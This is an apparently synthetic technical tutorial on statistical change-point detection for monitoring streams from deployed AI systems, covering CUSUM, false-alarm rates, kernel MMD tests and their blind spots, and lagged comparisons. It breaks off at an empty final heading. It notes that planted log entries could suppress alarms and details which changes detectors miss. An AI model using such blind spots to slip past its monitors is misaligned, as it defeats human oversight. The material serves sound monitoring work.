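# Detecting distributional change in autocorrelated monitoring streams from AI systems

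## Monitoring streams, change points and false alarms

A monitoring stream is a time-ordered record of measurements from a running AI system, such as the length of each response, the number of tools the system called, or the score that a second model gave to each answer. Change-point detection is the field of statistics that studies whether and when the distribution behind such a record has changed. It grew out of industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart charted measurements of manufactured goods and raised an alarm at the first one outside fixed limits. The operator of an AI system has much the same task as a factory inspector, but successive measurements are rarely independent, and the change that matters may not affect the average.

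AI systems need such monitoring even when they have been tested before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that controlled tests cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use, and that a model may behave differently on two runs with the same input. It lists detecting drift among the difficulties practitioners still face. Providers can also alter a hosted model without changing its name or version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a measurement in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly queries to 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months, which flagged 37 likely changes. All but three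 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might reasonably expect to be the most stable.

### What the record contains

Ordinary logs already contain much that can be monitored. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for recording calls to a model, has fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the number of input, output and cached input tokens, the reason generation stopped, the type of any error, and a conversation identifier. Recording prompts and responses is optional because they may contain personal data. An operator who keeps the defaults therefore has counts and categories but no text, and must turn on content logging before computing text embeddings or judge scores.

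Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives a compact way to write all this down. Each completed interaction is a triple

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),$$

in which $t$ numbers the steps, $P_t$ stands for the model's input (the prompt and any added context), $R_t$ for its answer, and $U_t$ for any feedback that arrives afterwards from a user, a tool or the environment. A scoring function reduces the triple to a single quantity, $S_t = \phi_t(X_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$, in which $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for everything observed up to the previous step. The score might be a token count, a 0 or 1 for refusal, or a calibration error. The sequence $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ is the monitoring stream.

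In this notation, a change can start in several places. Xie treats the response as a random draw whose distribution depends on the prompt, the history and the deployment as a whole, including the model, the decoding settings and the retrieval system. A new population of users changes $P_t$, an unannounced model update changes how $R_t$ is generated, a broken tool changes $U_t$, and a revised judge changes $\phi_t$. Any of these can shift $S_t$, and the score alone is not enough to identify which one did. Each interaction can also depend on earlier ones. A user who meets a refusal may rephrase the request and be refused again, so one refusal in the log raises the chance of another soon after.

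### Distributions, dependence and change points

The marginal distribution of a stream is the distribution of a single observation, ignoring its place in the order. Two streams can share it and still look quite different. Suppose that a system refuses 10% of requests. In one log the refusals lie scattered at random; in another they come in clumps, with long quiet stretches between. Both have the same marginal distribution, a 10% chance of a 1 and a 90% chance of a 0. They differ in autocorrelation, the correlation between observations of one stream at different times. At a gap of $h$ steps it is

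$$\rho(h) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S_t, S_{t+h})}{\mathrm{Var}(S_t)},$$

which is zero at every gap for the scattered log and positive at short gaps for the clumped one.

The formula assumes that $\rho(h)$ does not depend on $t$. This holds if the stream is stationary, a stronger condition under which any block of consecutive observations has the same joint distribution wherever in time the block begins. Stationarity neither requires independence nor follows from it. The clumped log can be stationary if clumps are as likely in March as in June. A stream of independent observations is not stationary if their average rises over time.

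A change point is a time $\nu$ at which the distribution generating the observations changes. In the simplest case, $S_t$ follows a distribution $F_0$ for $t < \nu$ and another distribution $F_1$ from $\nu$ onward. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2026), in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces*, describe the problem as operators usually encounter it. A historical reference sample of $m$ observations shares one marginal distribution, and monitoring from observation $m+1$ tests whether later observations still follow it, allowing for dependence between neighbouring observations. The marginal distribution stays the same when a log changes from scattered refusals to clumped ones at the same 10% rate, so a test of this kind cannot detect that change. For that reason, Xie suggests that the conditional distribution of the score given its past may be more relevant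 for interaction streams.

In offline change detection, the analyst has all $n$ observations, can compare the data before and after any candidate time, and wants to know whether and where changes occurred. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from the sequential, or online, problem, in which observations arrive one at a time and the operator must decide after each whether to raise an alarm. The operator can't use later observations to make that decision, and random variation can cause a false alarm at every step, so online detection needs its own error measures.

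### Measuring false alarms

Write $T$ for the number of observations up to the alarm. The decision to stop at step $n$ may use only the first $n$ observations, a property that makes $T$ what probabilists call a stopping time. The average run length (ARL) is the expected value of $T$ when nothing ever changes:

$$\mathrm{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T],$$

where the subscript marks a change point postponed to infinity. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate, the long-run frequency of false alarms if the operator restarts the procedure after each one.

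For a stream with one observation a minute, an ARL of 10,080 means one false alarm a week on average, because a week has 10,080 minutes. The ARL counts observations, so on a service that logs 100 responses a second, the same ARL means a false alarm about every 101 seconds on average. False alarm rates also add up across streams. An operator who watches 100 metrics, each with an ARL of one week, should expect about 14 false alarms a day.

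Someone on call for a day may prefer a different number, the probability of a false alarm within a fixed horizon of $m$ observations. If $T$ has a geometric distribution, meaning that the chance of an alarm is the same at every step regardless of how long the system has been quiet, the two measures are tied together by

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm within } m) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{ARL}}\right)^m.$$

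With an average run length (ARL) of 10,080 minutes, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 13% over a day, 63% over a week and nearly 99% over thirty days. To hold the thirty-day probability to 5%, the operator needs an ARL of about 842,000 minutes, or 585 days.

Theory and simulation both suggest that run lengths should be close to geometric. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for a class of charts the suitably scaled run length approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, as the alarm threshold rises. Intuitively, the chart's value repeatedly falls back to low levels, and each excursion is nearly independent of the earlier ones, with the same small chance of reaching the threshold. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change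 of Unknown Duration*, checked the approximation by simulating four detection rules ten million times each at an ARL of about 200. The run lengths were close to geometric, and in a further comparison the formula came within 12% of the simulated window probabilities.

Both results concern charts with known distributions and, in the simulations, independent observations. Without assumptions like these, the ARL can be badly misleading. Sokolov and colleagues proved that a lower limit on the ARL, however high, does not by itself cap the probability of a false alarm within a window. Conversely, if the probability of an alarm in the next $m$ steps never exceeds $\alpha$, however long the system has gone without one, then the ARL is at least $1 + m(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. A 1% limit on each day's false-alarm probability therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 99 days.

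The geometric formula can fail when the operator estimates the alarm limit from a reference sample, which is common practice. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) proves that false alarms at different times then depend on one another even if the observations are independent, because every new observation is compared with the same limit and so is affected by the same estimation error. In an extreme case, an operator collects one day of independent scores, 1,440 of them, and then raises an alarm whenever a score falls below the lowest in that sample. The probability of no alarm in the next $t$ observations is $1440/(1440+t)$, because the lowest of all $1440+t$ scores must lie in the reference day. The chance of a false alarm on the first day of monitoring is therefore one half, yet the ARL is infinite, because it is the sum of these probabilities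 over all $t$, which diverges.

A stricter kind of control limits the probability that any false alarm ever occurs, whereas a rule with a finite ARL is certain to raise one eventually. Boniece and colleagues treat this open-ended case as well as monitoring that stops after a set number of observations. In the open-ended case, the evidence required for an alarm must increase over time, because random variation has unlimited opportunities to cross a fixed boundary.

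### Measuring delay

Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm it causes. Its average depends on when the change happens and on the chart's state at that moment, so theorists usually report a worst case. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, began the theory of minimizing delay at a given ARL. According to the retrospective *Beyond boundaries* (2024), he used the largest expected delay over all possible change points and all possible histories before the change. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder criterion, which averages over those histories and keeps the maximum over change points.

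Neither measure suits every operator. If a provider deploys a faulty update and withdraws it an hour later, an alarm after two hours is of little use. For changes of limited duration, Sokolov and colleagues recommend instead maximising the probability of detecting the change within the available window, while limiting the probability of a false alarm over a window.

### Page's cumulative sum

Shewhart's charts use only the latest observation, which makes them slow to find small, lasting changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. Suppose that the density of the observations is $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ after it, and that both are known. The log-likelihood ratio

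$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

is positive when $x$ fits the changed distribution better and negative when it fits the original better. Its average is negative before the change and positive after. Page's recursion adds up these values and returns to zero whenever the total would turn negative:

$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The chart raises an alarm when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold $b$. The reset prevents a long quiet period from accumulating a negative total that later evidence would first have to offset. Resetting is also equivalent to choosing, at each step, the past time with the most support as the change point.

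For a score with standard deviation 1 whose mean may rise from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio is $x - 0.5$. Here are eight standardised response lengths. The change occurs at the fifth, and the threshold is 3.

| Observation | Score $x$ | $x - 0.5$ | $W_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
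| 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

The alarm comes at the eighth observation. No single score is as much as two standard deviations from normal, so a Shewhart chart with the usual three-standard-deviation limits would not have raised an alarm.

A lower threshold would bring the alarm sooner, at a price. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated stream whose mean rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a shift too small for the eye. With a threshold of 2 the chart raised its alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1 it would have raised a false one at observation 112. (This is a single run, so the figure of 60 does not estimate the average delay.)

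In the stream 1, −1, 1, −1, 2, −2, 2, −2, the spread doubles while the mean stays at zero. The same chart takes the values 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, and it never rises above 1.5, however long the second pattern continues. The regular alternation keeps the arithmetic short. In a random stream, the wider swings would sometimes carry the chart over its threshold, but its average step would still be −0.5, as before the change. If the spread had halved, as it might if a model began to give answers of nearly uniform length, the chart would have fluctuated less than under normal operation.

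A CUSUM for the right alternative avoids this problem. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are normal densities with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 2, the log-likelihood ratio is $0.375x^2 - 0.693$. Every observation of size 1 lowers the total, every observation of size 2 adds 0.807, and the chart passes 3 at the eighth observation. The recursion works in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the operator guessed the kind of change correctly. Methods that compare whole distributions, such as those built on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), are meant to make that guess less important.

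### The delay law

How quickly an alarm can come depends on how different the two distributions are. The measure that matters is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(f_1 \| f_0) = \int f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx,$$

the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation from the changed distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. For independent observations with known $f_0$ and $f_1$, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is, to first order,

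$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\mathrm{ARL})}{D(f_1 \| f_0)}$$

as the ARL grows large. Each observation after the change adds $D$ units of evidence on average, and a rule with the required ARL has to collect about $\log(\mathrm{ARL})$ units before it stops. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit asymptotically, and George Moustakides later showed that it is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion at every ARL.

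When the mean of a normal score rises by $\mu$ standard deviations, $D = \mu^2/2$. At an ARL of 10,080, whose logarithm is 9.2, the law gives a delay of about 18 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, 74 for half of one, and 1,844 for a tenth, which is 31 hours on the one-a-minute stream. Lengthening the ARL adds comparatively little delay. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated the shift of half a standard deviation and found that delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the ARL, by eight observations per unit, as the law predicts. For that shift, going from one false alarm a week to one a year would add about 32 minutes of delay.

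The law describes large ARLs and is less informative when the delay it gives is very short. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to detecting the point in a text where a language model starts to hallucinate. Using 33 features per token and a simple Gaussian model of them, the study estimates a divergence of about 3.5 units per token. For an ARL of 100 tokens, the formula would give a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, which indicates that the features separate the two states well but is not a precise forecast.

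For CUSUM with threshold $b$, the average run length to a false alarm satisfies $\mathrm{ARL} \geq e^b$. A threshold of $\log 10{,}080 \approx 9.2$ therefore guarantees an ARL of at least a week of one-minute observations, while the threshold of 3 in the worked example guarantees only 20 observations.

The proof of the bound uses a second running score, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic $R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\Lambda_n$, where $\Lambda_n = f_1(X_n)/f_0(X_n)$ and $R_0 = 0$. It sums the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. Before a change, $\Lambda_n$ has mean one whatever the earlier observations were, because $\int (f_1/f_0) f_0 = 1$. The expected value of $R_n$ therefore grows by one at each step, and under mild conditions its expected value at the alarm equals the expected number of steps, $\mathbb{E}_\infty[R_T] = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$. Whenever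 $W_n$ is positive, $R_n$ is at least $e^{W_n}$, so $R_T$ exceeds $e^b$, and hence so does the ARL, $\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$.

The bound requires $\Lambda_n$ to average at most one whatever came before. If one high score makes another likely, $\Lambda_n$ tends to average more than one when the chart is already high, and the bound no longer follows. Positive autocorrelation widens the swings of any running sum in this way.

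### A guarantee as an argument

A detection guarantee depends on five premises. If they hold, a given rule will run for at least a stated number of observations on average before a false alarm (or keep the probability of a false alarm over a horizon below a stated level), and it will raise an alarm within a stated delay after a change of a given size.

1. The statistic responds to the change. A chart for the mean supports no useful promise about delay when only the spread moves, however sound its ARL.

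2. The reference sample is representative. In practice nobody hands the operator $f_0$; it comes from past data. A sample from a quiet weekend describes weekend traffic, and even a well-chosen sample carries its own accidents into every later comparison.

3. Dependence between observations is absent or correctly allowed for. Conversations, shared caches and retries all link neighbouring entries in a log. Boniece and colleagues do not need independence, but they put a condition in its place, namely that the influence of the distant past fades fast enough.

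4. Normal behaviour does not move. Xie lists shifting prompts, changing user populations and evolving document collections as ordinary features of deployment. To a rule with a fixed reference each of these is a genuine change in distribution, even if the operator regards it as business as usual.

5. The inputs come from an unchanged and uncorrupted source. If a team starts to send deliberately harder prompts, the scores change while the model stays the same. If a logging fault writes zeros, or someone plants misleading entries, the stream no longer measures the system at all. The alarm may then be correct about the stream and wrong about the model, and a few well-placed false entries may also keep a real change from raising one.

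## Measuring a difference between distributions

Kernel methods compare two whole samples, usually a reference sample and a recent one. They estimate a number that is zero when the two distributions are the same and, for a suitable kernel, positive whenever they differ. The operator has to choose the kernel, and that choice determines which changes stand out from random variation and which are nearly undetectable.

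### From observations to features

A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores the similarity of two observations. It must be symmetric, and for any observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any weights $c_1,\dots,c_n$ the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j k(x_i,x_j)$ must not be negative. Every function with these properties is an inner product of features: there is a map $\varphi$ from observations to vectors such that

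$$k(x,y) = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(y) \rangle.$$

The vectors live in the kernel's feature space, which the literature calls a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

The kernel $k(x,y) = xy + x^2y^2$ has features $\varphi(x) = (x, x^2)$. If a score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average feature vector is $(0, 1)$. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays at 0, the average becomes $(0, 4)$, so a change in the score's spread appears as a change in the mean of its features. The average feature vector $\mu_P = \mathbb{E}[\varphi(X)]$, where $X$ is an observation from the distribution $P$, is called the mean embedding of $P$. Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, build a detector that replaces each observation with its feature vector and then looks for a change in the mean.

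Two features are not enough to describe a distribution. A skewed score and a symmetric one with the same mean and variance have the same average $(x, x^2)$, so this kernel cannot separate them. A characteristic kernel is one for which different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is the usual example,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $\nu$ sets the distance over which similarity fades. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but the calculations below use only the values of $k$.

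### The maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between $P$ and $Q$ is the distance between their mean embeddings. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 = \langle\mu_P,\mu_P\rangle + \langle\mu_Q,\mu_Q\rangle - 2\langle\mu_P,\mu_Q\rangle .$$

An inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, so with $X, X'$ drawn from $P$ and $Y, Y'$ from $Q$, all independent,

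$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[k(X,X') + k(Y,Y') - 2k(X,Y)\big].$$

The first two terms measure how similar observations are to others from their own distribution, and the third measures how similar they are across the two distributions. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) note in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* that the MMD is a metric when the kernel is characteristic, so it is zero only when $P = Q$.

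Given $m$ reference observations $x_i$ and $n$ recent ones $y_j$, the estimate replaces the expected value of each term by an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

Leaving out the pairs $i=j$ makes the estimate unbiased if the observations are independent. It can then fall slightly below zero when the two distributions are the same. Autocorrelation biases the estimate because neighbouring observations resemble each other, which inflates the first two averages even when nothing has changed.

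The CUSUM for the mean could not detect the change of spread in the stream 1, −1, 1, −1, 2, −2, 2, −2. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the average kernel value is 0.424 within the first four values, 0.334 within the last four, and 0.309 across the halves. The estimate is $0.424 + 0.334 - 2 \times 0.309 \approx 0.139$, although both halves have mean zero.

The computing time grows with the square of the sample size. In *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) compare this quadratic-time estimate with a faster one that uses each observation in only one small group of comparisons. The faster estimate takes time proportional to the sample size but is noisier.

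### What the bandwidth decides

For normal distributions and a Gaussian kernel the three averages have a closed form. If the difference of two observations is normal with mean $\delta$ and variance $s^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,k = \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{\nu^2+s^2}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2(\nu^2+s^2)}\right).$$

Let $P$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $Q$ normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The difference has variance 2 within $P$, 8 within $Q$ and 5 across them. With bandwidth 1,

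$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{9}} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.577 + 0.333 - 0.816 = 0.094.$$

If instead only the mean rises, by $\mu$ standard deviations, the squared MMD is $\frac{2}{\sqrt3}(1-e^{-\mu^2/6})$, which reaches 0.094 at $\mu = 0.71$. With this kernel, doubling the spread therefore moves the distribution as far from normal as raising the mean by about 0.71 standard deviations.

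The exchange rate depends on the bandwidth. The raw values are not comparable between bandwidths, because the random error of the estimate also changes. The last two columns below therefore divide each squared MMD by the standard deviation that the estimate would have with no change and two independent samples of 100.

| Bandwidth | Squared MMD, spread doubled | Mean shift with the same value | Spread doubled, relative to noise | Mean up by 1, relative to noise |
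|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.71 | 12 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.59 | 12 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 35 |

The narrowest kernel is weak against both changes because its value is close to zero for most pairs of points. The widest is the best of the four at detecting the change in mean and the worst at detecting the change in spread. When $\nu$ is much larger than the distances between data points, the kernel is close to $1 - \|x-y\|^2/(2\nu^2)$, and the squared MMD depends almost only on the difference in means. The effect of a mean shift on the squared MMD then shrinks like $1/\nu^2$, while the effect of a change in variance shrinks like $1/\nu^4$. A characteristic kernel guarantees that the squared MMD is positive for every change, but not that it is large enough to detect.

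### The median heuristic

Most users set the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of observations, which is called the median heuristic. Garreau and colleagues divide this median by $\sqrt{2}$, while others use it undivided. For a standard normal reference sample, the median distance is 0.95, so the bandwidth of 1 in the example is close to the undivided median.

Garreau and colleagues compared the heuristic's bandwidth with bandwidths selected to maximise a measure of test power. With the quadratic-time estimate, the bandwidths were almost identical for large shifts in a normal mean, but the paper does not explain why. For changes in variance, they judged the heuristic's bandwidth too large for the scale of the change, although it lost little efficiency when the change was modest.

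The heuristic fails more seriously when the data have more than one scale. Suppose a third of a system's replies are stock answers of about 50 tokens, and the rest are spread evenly from 500 to 2,500 tokens. The median distance between replies, which the heuristic uses as the bandwidth, is about 850 tokens. Two replies that differ by 20 tokens then have a kernel similarity above 0.999, so the stock answers could become several times more variable with almost no effect on the MMD.

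The median-distance rule fails on binary records. If a system refuses 10% of requests, 82% of pairs of outcomes are identical, so the median distance is zero and the Gaussian kernel divides by zero. In *Nonparametric data segmentation in multivariate time series via joint characteristic functions*, McGonigle and Cho (2023) set the kernel's scale by hand because of a similar problem with a 0/1 record of US recessions.

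Trying several bandwidths helps, as long as the choice does not use the data under test. *DOMIC* (2026), which presents a detector for changes in dependence, repeated its experiments at a quarter, a half, one, two and four times the median heuristic. Half the heuristic value did better, but the paper kept the heuristic for its main results because the better value was identified only from the outcomes. An operator can avoid this problem by choosing the bandwidth from the reference sample before monitoring begins. Boniece and colleagues prove that, for a class of bounded kernels, their monitoring procedure remains valid when the bandwidth comes from that sample.

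### Other measures of difference

Energy distance uses distances where the MMD uses similarities:

$$D(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|.$$

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proved that every energy distance of this type is an MMD for a kernel built from the distance, and that every MMD is a generalised energy distance. In practice, the ordinary energy distance differs in that it has no bandwidth to set and is unbounded, so heavy tails matter. When Boniece and colleagues use the ordinary distance, their theory requires the kernel term to have finite moments of an order above two, which a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian always has. Boundedness also helps when some observations are corrupted. In the worked example, energy distance gives a doubled standard deviation the same value as a mean shift of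 0.57, much as a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 3 does.

Tests based on empirical distribution functions compare the share of observations at or below each value $z$ in the two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between these shares. For the two normal distributions, that gap is 0.16, the same as for a mean shift of 0.41, so this test gives the change of spread less weight than either of the previous measures. The test is very convenient for independent, continuous observations because its false-alarm probability does not depend on the underlying distribution. This convenience is largely lost for embeddings, since vectors have no natural order from low to high.

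The characteristic function of a distribution $P$, $\phi_P(u) = \mathbb{E}[e^{iuX}]$, is the average over $P$ of a wave with frequency $u$, and its values at all frequencies determine $P$ completely. Integrating $|\phi_P(u)-\phi_Q(u)|^2$ against a weight function measures the difference between $P$ and $Q$. McGonigle and Cho use the fact that a Gaussian weight turns this integral into a squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The weight's width in frequency is the inverse of the kernel's bandwidth, so a wide kernel puts most of the weight on low frequencies, where mean shifts appear, while a narrow one spreads it over fine detail that a small sample cannot estimate well. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic because the weight is positive at every frequency.

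Histogram methods count observations in bins and compare the proportions. They also fit the framework. If $k(x,y)$ is 1 when $x$ and $y$ share a bin and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is $\sum_b (p_b - q_b)^2$, where $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the proportions in bin $b$. Histogram methods miss any change within a bin. With two bins divided at zero, both normal distributions in the example put half their mass in each bin, so the difference is zero. With four bins divided at the quartiles of the reference distribution, the proportions go from 25% each to 37%, 13%, 13% and 37%, which reveals the change. A regular grid becomes useless in high dimension, because ten intervals on each of 20 coordinates make $10^{20}$ bins. Methods such as Kernel QuantTree fit the bins to the reference sample instead.

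### What cosine similarity misses

Cosine similarity, $k(x,y) = \langle x,y\rangle/(\|x\|\|y\|)$, is the standard way to compare text embeddings, and it is a valid kernel. Its features are the embeddings scaled to length one. With this kernel, the MMD is the distance between the means of the scaled embeddings under the two distributions, so it cannot detect a change that leaves the mean the same.

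Suppose that a system's answers fall into two equal groups whose embeddings point north and south, and that after an update they point east and west. No answer resembles any earlier one, but the average direction is zero in both periods, so the MMD with a cosine kernel is also zero. A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\nu = 1$ on the same unit vectors gives a squared MMD of 0.40. This kernel equals $e^{-(1-c)/\nu^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between two embeddings, so an operator who already stores cosines can compute it with almost no extra computation. It still ignores the embeddings' original lengths, because they have been scaled to unit length.

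A kernel that emphasizes the mean can make sense when the mean matters most. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) suggests adding a small multiple of a Gaussian kernel to the linear kernel $x^\top y$. The sum is still characteristic but gives extra weight to differences in the mean. In the paper's experiments, however, tests using unbounded kernels such as the linear one often needed large samples for accurate false-positive rates.

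### High dimension

Text embeddings often have hundreds of coordinates, which makes the distances between observations nearly equal. For vectors of 768 independent standard normal coordinates, the distance between two observations varies by less than 3% around its average. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) calculates that the median heuristic sets the squared bandwidth at about twice the total variance, which here is 1,536. Nearly every kernel value then lies between 0.57 and 0.64. Over this narrow range the Gaussian kernel is almost linear in squared distance, so it behaves like the very wide kernel in the table, detecting differences in means well and other differences poorly.

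Even a mean shift is harder to detect when most coordinates carry no information about it. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argued in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that earlier claims of good performance in high dimension rested on unfair comparisons, in which the size of the change grew with the dimension. They showed that the power of these tests falls polynomially with dimension when the change does not grow.

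In the normal example, suppose the mean of one coordinate rises by one standard deviation and the squared bandwidth is twice the total variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.5 whatever the number of coordinates, but going from 1 coordinate to 768 reduces the squared MMD from 0.166 to 0.0004, a factor of about 420. The noise falls by a factor of only about 19, so the operator needs roughly 22 times as many observations to detect the change equally reliably.

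A narrower kernel can recover some of the lost sensitivity. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) tested whether kernels could detect a rotation of image features that moved the data as far as a comparison mean shift. With the median heuristic, the test detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs at 780 samples per side, and in every run only at 10,000 samples or more. MMDAgg, a test that combines several bandwidths, detected it in every run at 2,500 samples or more. On simulated, normally distributed data in 768 dimensions, the median heuristic needed about ten times as many samples as narrow bandwidths or MMDAgg.

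For mean shifts, the advice is the opposite. According to *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014), power was poor when the bandwidth grew more slowly than the square root of the dimension, and best when it grew at least that fast, as it does under the median heuristic. No single bandwidth suits both kinds of change, which is a good reason to combine several.

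Another remedy is to detect fewer kinds of change. In *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics*, Ray Choudhury and Xie (2026) compare the distribution functions of each coordinate separately and average the results. Their measure needs no bandwidth and does not change when a coordinate is rescaled. However, it is zero whenever every coordinate keeps its own distribution, even if the coordinates have become correlated, and they exclude such changes from what the measure is meant to detect.

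### Changes in order

All the comparisons so far ignore the order of observations, so shuffling the recent log would not change the MMD. Suppose an agent calls one of two tools, search or read, at each step. In normal operation, it chooses each tool with equal probability, independently of its earlier calls. Then it starts to get stuck and repeats its previous choice 90% of the time. Each tool still accounts for half of all calls, so, as with the clumped refusals, no kernel on single calls can detect the change, even if the kernel is characteristic.

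Pairs of successive calls do reveal the stuck state. In normal operation, the four pairs search–search, search–read, read–search and read–read each make up 25% of the log. In the stuck state, search–search and read–read make up 45% each, and the other two pairs 5% each. With a kernel that is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is $4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. For numerical streams, the same method applies a Gaussian or similar kernel to the vectors $Y_t = (X_t, X_{t+\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the lag. It compares joint distributions of two observations $\ell$ steps apart instead of marginal distributions. Successive pairs overlap, so they are dependent even if the calls are not, and thresholds have to allow for this.

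McGonigle and Cho's method, NP-MOJO, uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to find changes in recorded streams. It slides two neighbouring windows along the data, computes the squared MMD between pairs of observations a fixed lag apart in one window and those in the other, and reports a change at each local peak above a threshold. The threshold comes from a resampling scheme that imitates the dependence in the data.

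In their illustration, the mean of a series of 1,000 values shifts by 0.7 at time 300. At time 650, the correlation between neighbouring values changes from 0.5 to −0.5 while the variance stays at 1. At lag 0, which uses single observations, the statistic peaks at the first change and stays flat at the second. At lag 1 it peaks at both. At lag 2 it is flat at the second change again, because $0.5^2 = (-0.5)^2$ and so the correlation two steps apart is 0.25 throughout. The choice of lag therefore matters as much as the choice of bandwidth. McGonigle and Cho use lags 0, 1 and 2 in their simulations and suggest lags that match known cycles, such as 3 and 12 for monthly data.

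The simulations covered several kinds of change, with 1,000 series of 1,000 observations for each kind. The table gives the percentage of series in which a method found the correct number of changes. E-Divisive is based on energy distance and KCPA on kernels, and both assume independent observations.

| What changes | NP-MOJO, lags 0–2 | NP-MOJO, lag 0 | E-Divisive | KCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two coordinates | 99.9 | 99.7 | 10.1 | 66.2 |
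| Correlation between neighbours in time, from −0.8 to 0.8 and back | 98.6 | not detectable | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| How large values cluster in time | 72.7 | 53.3 | 32.7 | 26.2 |
| Shape of the noise in an autocorrelated series | 91.4 | 80.9 | 7.2 | 48.1 |

In the second row, E-Divisive reported at least two changes too many in 95% of series. It compares only marginal distributions, which never changed, so its detections came from autocorrelation that its threshold did not account for. NP-MOJO at lag 0 correctly reported no changes in 85% of the same series.

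Comparing pairs of observations can miss patterns that involve three or more. For example, a log might consist of blocks of three calls, where independent coin flips decide whether each of the first two is search or read, and the third is search if they match and read if they differ. Any two calls, at any lag, look like two independent coin flips, so detecting the rule requires vectors of at least three calls. Longer vectors can detect longer patterns, but each added observation raises the dimension of the comparison and brings back the difficulties of high-dimensional kernels.

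### Monitoring order alone

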